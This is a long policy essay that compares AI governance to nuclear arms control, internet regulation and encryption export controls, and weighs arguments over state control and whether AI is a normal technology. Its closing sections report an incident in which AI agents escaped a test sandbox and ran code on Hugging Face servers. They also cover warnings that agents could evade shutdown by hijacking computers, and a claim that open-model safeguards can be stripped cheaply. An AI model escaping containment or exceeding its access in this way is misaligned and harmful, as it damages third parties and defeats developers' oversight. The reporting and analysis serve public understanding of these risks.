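In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of its report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants assumed inspections alone would fail. A country that ran its own uranium mines and plants might divert some of the material, so the consultants did not want countries to run them.

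Instead, a UN body called the Atomic Development Authority would own every mine and refinery and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless in a weapon. Fuel cannot be denatured in this way, though the consultants thought it could. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. Once the authority existed, the United States would hand over its bombs, material and factories in stages.

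President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because conservatives in Congress found him acceptable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told a UN commission that it had met "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made the proposal tougher and friendlier to business. Private companies would do the mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had revealed anything comparable.

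Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that began with American disarmament. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first.

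An online essay, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, compares this episode to a pause in AI development, with the leading country offering to put its technology under international control and a fearful rival refusing. But the American offer was less generous than this comparison suggests. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, both unknown to the Americans. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to proceed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union also hoped to learn about the American programme.

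Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. To convince the Americans that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, inspectors would have needed to travel widely there, and Soviet leaders saw such access as a threat to their survival. A similar problem would arise today if American inspectors wanted to enter a Chinese data centre that also ran military software. The dispute over the Security Council veto mattered much less, because the only serious punishment for a great power that broke the agreement would have been war, which other countries could start without the Council's permission.

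### How much did the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieve?

The IAEA opened in 1957 with a much smaller role than the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946. It promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not use it to make weapons, but it does not own their mines or plants. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts these checks, known as safeguards, as part of the plan's legacy.

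The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear states. Other countries that joined would give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they would have access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear states would promise to negotiate disarmament.

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Ten countries have built them so far, and nine still have them, because South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel might all have the bomb by 1973. Only China and, almost certainly, Israel had it by then, although India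 and South Africa built bombs later.

The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks good on a simple count. Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, only North Korea built its first after joining, and it announced its withdrawal before its first test. Five of the others had weapons before the treaty opened for signature, and Israel probably did too. India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs while outside the treaty.

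Countries that wanted a nuclear bomb had a good reason not to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its members' restraint partly reflects who chose to join. Asterisk compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. It had no effective verification, France and China declined to join at first, and several countries with active weapons programmes also stayed out.

Other causes kept down the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and Australia could rely on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan worked secretly on weapons in the 1970s and gave up under American pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A brief from the Quincy Institute warns that this kind of cooperation between the great powers has broken down in recent years.

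Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had less interest in nuclear weapons to begin with. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this and still found that joining made a country less likely to pursue them. The treaty is therefore probably part of the reason fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, but nobody can say how many it stopped. Kennedy may have overestimated how many would have built them without it. An AI treaty that copied only the text, without the protection and pressure that came with it, would probably achieve less.

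### How nuclear inspectors work

A country that accepts full inspections first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspectors then measure the material, check that each plant's layout matches its declared design, and use surveillance to watch what happens between visits. They also put seals on containers, so that nobody can open one without leaving a trace. The main calculation is like a shop's stocktaking:

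missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The difference between the amount of plutonium a plant should have and the amount measured there should be zero, but no measurement is perfect. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for one bomb. Suppose a large plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%. The possible error is 80 kg, so someone could steal enough for several bombs without the accounts showing a clear discrepancy. Inspectors therefore also need seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when the accounts seem to balance.

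Nuclear inspections help only if inspectors know that a plant exists. Iraq came close to building a bomb while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned how close only after the 1991 Gulf War. It then created the Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes it much easier to visit undeclared sites. The IAEA often relies on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look.

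Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, which detected the few known serious attempts at cheating. This is encouraging, but the record would not include undiscovered violations.

Agreements between the superpowers required inspectors to tell similar weapons apart. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a detector to distinguish the two by the neutrons from their warheads.

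### An AI counterpart for each step

Researchers have proposed an equivalent for most of these methods.

| Nuclear inspection | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count uranium and plutonium | Register advanced chips and track their sale | Chips emit no radiation, so smuggled ones are hard to find |
| Inspect enrichment plants | Inspect large data centres | The same building may hold many customers' secrets |
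| Use seals and cameras | Build chips that record how people use them | Owners may tamper with the chips |
| Detect test explosions with sensors | Require reports of large training runs | A training run produces no shock wave |
| Look for secret plants | Look for secret data centres | Small ones resemble other buildings |

Baker draws on a design by Yonadav Shavit for checking training runs. The chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the data and settings. An inspector could later repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether the result matched the fingerprint. Governments could use such a system to enforce rules, such as a requirement to stop training if a model becomes too good at hacking.

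Baker argues that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already overcome. Nearly all countries disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. His conclusions depend on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments beginning with a limited system that they can expand, as the IAEA did. It started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

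A large AI training run would be easier for inspectors to notice than some nuclear plants. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training, or roughly 3 × 10^21 in 90 days. By this rough estimate, a run of 10^26 would need about 32,000 of these chips for three months and, including cooling, around 45 megawatts of electricity. The centrifuges needed to make enough uranium for one bomb a year can fit in an ordinary industrial building and use little power, and Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until 2002.

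But the number of chips needed is likely to fall. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the same model's performance with about 4,000 chips after two years and 500 after four. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, and better algorithms cannot reduce it. AI inspectors, by contrast, would have to keep lowering their threshold and visiting more buildings.

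### Where the match fails

The biggest weakness of the analogy is still that AI models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. After a theft, chip inspections could limit how many copies people run at once, but they could not recover the model.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Laboratories in rival countries can measure a uranium sample and agree on how enriched it is. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test can predict whether an AI model will behave harmfully. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A treaty could therefore limit the size of training runs, which inspectors can measure, but nobody knows how closely the size of a run is related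 to the danger of the model it produces.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is developed mostly by private companies. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Companies have commercial secrets to protect and may move to places with weaker rules. This makes inspection harder, though IAEA inspectors already visit company-owned nuclear plants. But in some respects AI has fewer suppliers to watch. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines it can buy only from the Dutch company ASML.

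### The case against the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn do not expect that concentration to last. Their 2025 AI Frontiers article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They doubt that chips meet this condition, citing reports of large-scale smuggling into China and the strong incentive for Chinese companies to make their own. They think export controls can delay the spread of AI but not stop it.

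They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old bomb changes its position in the world, whereas AI is more like an engine, whose value depends on how well it performs. If they are right, there is no single point at which a country becomes an AI power, so there is no obvious threshold for a treaty to use. They concede that superintelligence might create such a point but call the concept ambiguous and unproven. They prefer to model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Standards can make ordinary products safer, but a government that wanted a decisive military advantage would have little reason to follow them.

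Klyman and Piliero would focus on how countries behave. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and to give warning of some of them. A similar agreement for AI could require countries to report serious incidents or announce large training runs. Klyman and Piliero also cite the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

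Such agreements are easier to reach because they require less, but they can be hard to enforce. In another example, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged in 2015 not to steal trade secrets through hacking. American officials accused China of breaking the pledge within about three years.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn of a "nuclear analogy trap". One of the two mistakes they describe is comparing AI with the bomb because both are disruptive. They argue that this shows only that each stands out from other technologies of its time, which doesn't mean the two are alike. They also argue that a nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, whereas nobody can say in advance what form the danger from AI will take. This is a good objection to copying the IAEA, whose inspectors know what they are looking for.

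The other mistake is to treat the United States and China as a new pair of Cold War superpowers. The American and Chinese economies depend heavily on each other, whereas the American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other. Many other countries and companies also matter in AI. Su and Jia add that some American hawks promote the Cold War comparison to win support for a tougher policy on China.

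Their evidence that export controls backfire is weaker. They cite a January 2025 American rule that would have restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the Commerce Department withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. DeepSeek's success may show the limits of earlier controls, but it cannot show what the 2025 rule would have done.

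### Must a technology this dangerous belong to the state?

In 1946 the American government owned every atomic bomb in the world, whereas private companies now own the most capable American AI models. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use one of these models, Anthropic's Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry.

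At the end of February Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, explained the government's position with a nuclear comparison. Dario Amodei had himself likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson thought that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every reason to destroy the company. This is a prediction about how states behave, and it becomes an argument for state control only if one also believes that elected leaders should have the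 final say over anything so powerful.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, replied in an essay that March. He accepted that the Pentagon could refuse to buy from Anthropic, but objected to it trying to ruin the company for rejecting its terms. He argued that AI resembles industrialisation more than a bomb, because it will change the whole economy and has thousands of uses. Although some factories could make weapons, governments restricted particular dangerous products and uses rather than taking control of every factory. Patel would have them treat AI the same way.

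Patel's comparison fits most uses of AI, but it gives companies less protection than he might like. In February 1942 the American government stopped the production of civilian cars so the factories could make tanks and aircraft. Governments have often directed private industry during wars, and the Defense Production Act descends from those wartime powers. A president who believed the country was in an AI emergency could also cite industrial history to justify directing AI companies.

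Nuclear history also gives the Pentagon only limited support. From 1946 to 1964 only the American government could legally own fissile material in the country, but contractors such as General Electric ran many of the plants. Congress gave control of the nuclear programme to a civilian commission, partly because many scientists and politicians did not trust the army with it. If AI is as dangerous as the bomb, that precedent supports strict limits on the military as well as on companies, whereas the Pentagon was asking for fewer limits on its own use of AI.

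Patel and Thompson may also have different systems in mind. A government could take custody of a model that can design a pathogen and leave the rest of the industry in private hands, much as it controls warheads without owning every nuclear power station. Separating the dangerous from the useful would be harder with AI, because the same model may be both.

### What would make rivals agree?

Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, but they still defend studying nuclear history. They think it shows that governments may take radical proposals seriously when a new technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon could do, and there may be no equally clear demonstration of what AI can do before governments have to act.

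Hatz summarises Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of why the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, but by 1968 the two superpowers could devastate each other, and both could gain by keeping the bomb from everyone else. Boudreaux therefore considers a broad AI agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and how restraint would benefit them.

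This explanation is persuasive for agreements that limit the leading powers, but less so for weaker agreements. The Soviet Union helped to found the IAEA in 1957, when its nuclear arsenal was still much smaller than the American one. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty also restricted other countries much more than the superpowers, which did not limit their own long-range missiles until 1972. By analogy, the United States and China might agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists well before they agreed to slow their own AI development.

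Losing control of AI could make both countries vulnerable even if neither threatened the other, but this would encourage an agreement only if both governments believed in the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe identify another obstacle, which is that AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. With nuclear weapons, more warheads add little to a country's security once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack.

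### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

The American and Chinese governments took different approaches to AI in 2025. In February, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. In July, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

The UN General Assembly chose a more modest approach. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting where governments discuss how to govern the technology. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel reviews evidence and has no power to inspect.

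New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended the same month. Baker's strongest examples of inspection between the superpowers came from that treaty and two earlier ones, all of which have now lapsed or collapsed. The inspection methods still work, but governments that want to copy them for AI can no longer cite a superpower treaty that is in force.

The United States and China took a small step towards cooperating on AI in September 2026, after Trump met Xi. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they would hold talks on advanced AI. Washington also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments used different names for the talks, which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

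The incident channel is close to what Klyman and Piliero recommended in 2024. It also resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a link can help a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack, but it doesn't let either side check what the other is building. The hotline came five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nine years before the first limits on the superpowers' long-range missiles.

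## The internet as a model of light regulation and as a warning

Horowitz and Kahn would rather govern AI through standards bodies than through nuclear-style inspections, and the internet is the largest technology run that way. Volunteers write its technical rules, and in most democracies people can offer a new service on it without a licence. Some people conclude from this history that governments should treat AI with similar restraint, and others that governments should act much sooner this time. Admirers of light regulation are mostly thinking of the network and the businesses that grew on it, while its critics are thinking of insecure software and social media.

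### Public money and volunteer standards

In May 1974 Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published a paper on how separate computer networks could exchange data. Each network would keep its own internal design. Computers called gateways would pass packets of data from one network to the next, and the computers at either end would check what had arrived and resend anything missing. Because the networks in the middle only carried packets, people could later add new uses, such as the web, without redesigning them. The paper was public, so anyone could build a compatible system. Vermeer considers its publication arguably the beginning of the internet.

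The American government paid for much of the early work on the internet. The Defense Department funded the first research contracts and test networks, and in the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the main long-distance network for universities. The NSF told its regional networks to look for commercial customers, which spread the costs, and encouraged companies to build long-distance lines. In April 1995 it closed its network and left the traffic to private companies. Light regulation therefore followed about two decades of public investment, whereas private investors have paid for most frontier AI.

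Engineers publish the internet's standards in documents called Requests for Comments, which anyone can read and criticise. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force have written many of them since 1986, deciding by "rough consensus" instead of votes. They once refused an American government request to change their protocols to make lawful surveillance easier.

These standards need little outside enforcement, because a company that ignores them sells products that cannot exchange data with anyone else's. AI safety standards lack this advantage, because a model that fails them may still work well for the people who pay for it.

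### The American legal choices of 1996 and 1997

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company that moderated nothing would have been safer. Congress reversed this in February 1996 with Section 230, which protects services whether or not they moderate. The same law made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, but in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of that ban and gave online speech the same strong protection as print. Five days later the Clinton administration published a policy on electronic commerce, which said that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

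That November, an appeals court interpreted Section 230 very broadly. Someone had posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and the advertisements included Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked the company to remove the posts. The court held that he could not sue the company even for being slow to act.

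American companies came to dominate the internet, and these rules probably helped, since a small firm could host millions of users' posts without checking each one. But the European Union gave hosting companies similar but conditional protection in 2000 and produced no equivalent of Google. The United States also had more venture capital, a large market with one main language and the universities that had built the network.

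Vermeer thinks the early internet may be the best case for governance led by private companies with public support, though he recommends this approach only for AI that poses little danger. A 2023 statement published by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" in AI. Vermeer replies that the statement's supporters need to explain how openness would deal with the most serious risks, including a race between rival states.

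Mark Zuckerberg has based part of his case for open models on Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, find that the comparison only partly holds. Outsiders can test both Linux and open-weight models for flaws. But a programmer who finds a bug in Linux can read the faulty code, write a repair and offer it to everyone, or take the whole project in a new direction. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model usually has no access to the training data, so they can only guess at the cause and adjust the finished model. They may have to wait for the original developer to fix it, as they would with a closed model. Nobel and colleagues also note that a malicious user can remove a model's safeguards for less than $200.

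### Rules that came after the harm

The internet's early users were mostly researchers who trusted one another. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. The program checked whether each computer was already running a copy. Morris expected administrators to block it by faking a positive result, so he made it ignore that result one time in seven. This rate was far too high, and copies accumulated until many machines could do nothing else.

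By most accounts, the worm infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris's friend Paul Graham has said he was present when people came up with the figure by guessing both the number of computers and the share infected. Congress's auditors estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

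The Defense Department responded within weeks by funding an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, but nobody rebuilt the internet around security. Engineers added security in layers, often as an option. Firefox users did not load more than half of their web pages over an encrypted connection until early 2017, 43 years after Cerf and Kahn's paper.

Critics of light regulation make a similar complaint about social media. In 2018 UN investigators reported that people in Myanmar had used Facebook to spread hatred before and during army attacks that drove more than 700,000 members of the Rohingya minority out of the country. Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to prevent this misuse. The European Union's main law on such platforms, the Digital Services Act, took full effect in February 2024, twenty years after Facebook opened.

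The evidence about social media's effect on ordinary users is weaker. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks in 2018. Those users became less politically polarised and slightly happier than those who stayed, but they knew less about the news. A regulator acting in 2005 would have had even less evidence.

### The Collingridge dilemma

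*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British academic David Collingridge, describes the dilemma that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. Vermeer's example is the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. A different design might have made censorship harder, but the designers did not foresee the problem, and replacing the system now would be very expensive. Vermeer declines to say that more government control would have produced a better internet.

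AI does not fit the dilemma perfectly, because people warned about it long before it could do much, though they lacked evidence. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the modest policies of earlier years had felt like all that was possible, and that Claude Mythos Preview had since shown beyond doubt that AI threatened cybersecurity. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. By November he was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

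His argument about 2023 is reasonable as far as research goes, but it omits the other half of the dilemma, which is that waiting makes a slowdown harder to arrange. While researchers waited for models worth studying, AI companies gained customers, investors and political allies.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can reverse. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so his advice favours caution about publishing the most capable models. It also counts against laws that would be hard to undo, such as a licensing system that gave a few large companies permanent control of the industry.

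### What happened when America restricted encryption

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, is the clearest test of whether a government can restrict software itself. The United States classified it as a munition in 1954, and exporting it without permission was a crime. Few people outside government cared until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. The NSA had more success after 1979, when it began to discuss its concerns openly with academics and the two sides agreed on limited reviews of research papers.

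That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption. By the early 1990s American companies could generally export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second can test them all in 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, the same computer would need about 10^22 years. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

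Anyone determined to get strong encryption could do so. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters printed the program's code in a book and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American courts also began to treat computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

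Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but mainly among people with no strong reason to seek it out. The spies and criminals who worried the NSA most did have a strong reason.

Products weakened to meet the export rules stayed in use after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker who intercepted a connection could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, then break those keys with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable, and the affected sites included the NSA's public website. In 2023 Dutch researchers found a similar weakness in a European radio standard that police forces and infrastructure companies use. Its designers had secretly shortened the effective key in one version from 80 bits to 32.

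### From encryption to model weights

This history is a good argument against trying to recall model weights that are already public. It also suggests that a rule can do harm if it mostly stops careful users, such as a hospital that wants to test its own security, while determined attackers find copies elsewhere. A government that wants companies to build secret weaknesses into their models, perhaps so that its agencies can switch them off, should expect other people to find those weaknesses too.

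The case against controlling encryption, like the slogan that outlawing guns leaves only outlaws with guns, is weaker when applied to AI models that nobody has published. An encryption method can fit on a few pages, and activists printed one on T-shirts, so a competent programmer abroad could write a working version. Building a frontier model takes much more than a description, so the government has a chance to act while there are few developers. It never had that chance with encryption after 1976. Encryption also mainly protects people, so restricting it made them less safe, whereas restricting a model that could design a pathogen might make them safer.

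In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order resembles the encryption rules in its purpose and perhaps in its effect on American suppliers, whom foreign customers may decide they cannot rely on. But unlike Zimmermann, who could not have recalled his program, Anthropic can check who has an account.

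### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to develop much as the internet and electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that calling it normal "is not to understate its impact". They reject the idea that AI is like a new species that might slip out of human control.

Their case depends on how new technologies spread. In slides on the argument, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products people build with it and from the slower process of adopting those products and adapting to them. A test of a model's abilities does not show whether a product based on it is useful. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners rearranged whole buildings around them decades later. Hospitals and banks also have good reasons to test a new system before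 they trust it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies will usually have time to notice problems and correct them. They think people can control powerful systems by familiar means, including audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would strengthen the defences an attack has to get through instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands. An email filter, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

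*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, since a slow start is compatible with almost any later speed. A review in the legal journal Jotwell is more sympathetic to the original argument but points out that it does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses. Someone who believes AI is normal can still want to regulate it, as governments regulate electricity.

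Caution can also delay the benefits of AI without delaying its harms. A cautious hospital adopts AI more slowly, but this does not slow a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital, and may leave it with older defences.

The evidence fits the claim about slow adoption fairly well. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found no significant effect on their pay or hours through 2024. Those data predate the most capable AI agents, but Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a lag of some years.

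Two developments in 2026 are harder for them to account for. The first is that hackers have adopted agents quickly. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that in a single week in September, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of states and criminals using groups of agents to automate attacks. The second is AI's growing role in building AI, which Amodei says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for customers, so the caution that usually slows adoption hardly applies. However, Amodei is describing his own industry, and faster progress in models doesn't mean that the rest of the economy will change at the same speed.

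### The "cyber Pearl Harbor" that has not come

If AI is like the internet, it matters whether the internet endangers humanity. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, described a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down much of the power grid. The worst incidents of the internet era have looked rather different from the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which killed about 2,400 Americans.

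| Incident | Consequences |
|---|---|
| Attack on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers without electricity for up to six hours |
| WannaCry worm, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments in English hospitals |
| NotPetya attack, 2017 | About $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate |
| Colonial Pipeline attack, 2021 | A major fuel pipeline to the American East Coast shut for about five days |
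| Faulty CrowdStrike update, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, with no attacker involved |

Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that cyberattacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. These deaths are serious, though far fewer than Panetta had in mind. They largely go unnoticed because each one looks like an ordinary death in hospital.

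Several things may explain why the great attack never came. The states with the best hackers also have the most to fear from retaliation. Criminals usually want their victims to stay in business so that they can pay. Engineers can often work around the damage, as they did in Ukraine by going to substations and switching the power back on by hand. The warnings may also have persuaded companies to spend more on security. Some attackers may also be waiting. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing for a future conflict.

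Nothing in this record suggests that the internet alone could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A long worldwide outage could kill many people by disrupting food, medicine and payments, but people could rebuild. The record is less reassuring about AI agents, because much of the restraint came from attackers who feared retaliation or needed their victims to pay, and a program has neither motive.

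### What the Hugging Face agents did

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available example of agents doing something on the internet that nobody had asked for. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that an internal OpenAI research prototype was responsible for most of it, with some help from agents based on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After getting out of their test environment, the agents used exposed credentials and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they obtained limited private data. OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or the company's services.

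Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity three days later and announced its involvement on 21 July. The victim therefore knew of the attack before the developer realised that its own agents might be responsible.

Some specialists blame the people who ran the test. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured sandbox. He says they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the hack negligence and denies that it shows a super-capable AI going rogue. Sabin says OpenAI had switched off the safety filters for the test, so the agents were less restrained than a public product.

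Negligence is a good explanation of how the agents got out, but it is less reassuring about what they did next, because a developer that rewards agents for completing a task may get methods it never considered. Administrators stopped Morris's worm by closing the weaknesses it relied on. That might not have been enough to stop agents that looked for new weaknesses as they went.

### Could AI agents take over the internet?

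On 12 September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in July, might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Many security specialists objected to the word "entire". In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Misra said that the internet consists of separate networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different software. "There is no central switch to flip," he said, and he argued that the design is the same whether the attacker is a person or a model. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would happen.

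The other main objection is that an ordinary botnet costs little to run because its software is tiny, while agents need a large model and the chips to run it. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that this limits attackers. A company can cut off agents that use its model, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for computing. But Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Gulf News that an agent might rent or hack into outside computers, after which its developer could no longer turn it off.

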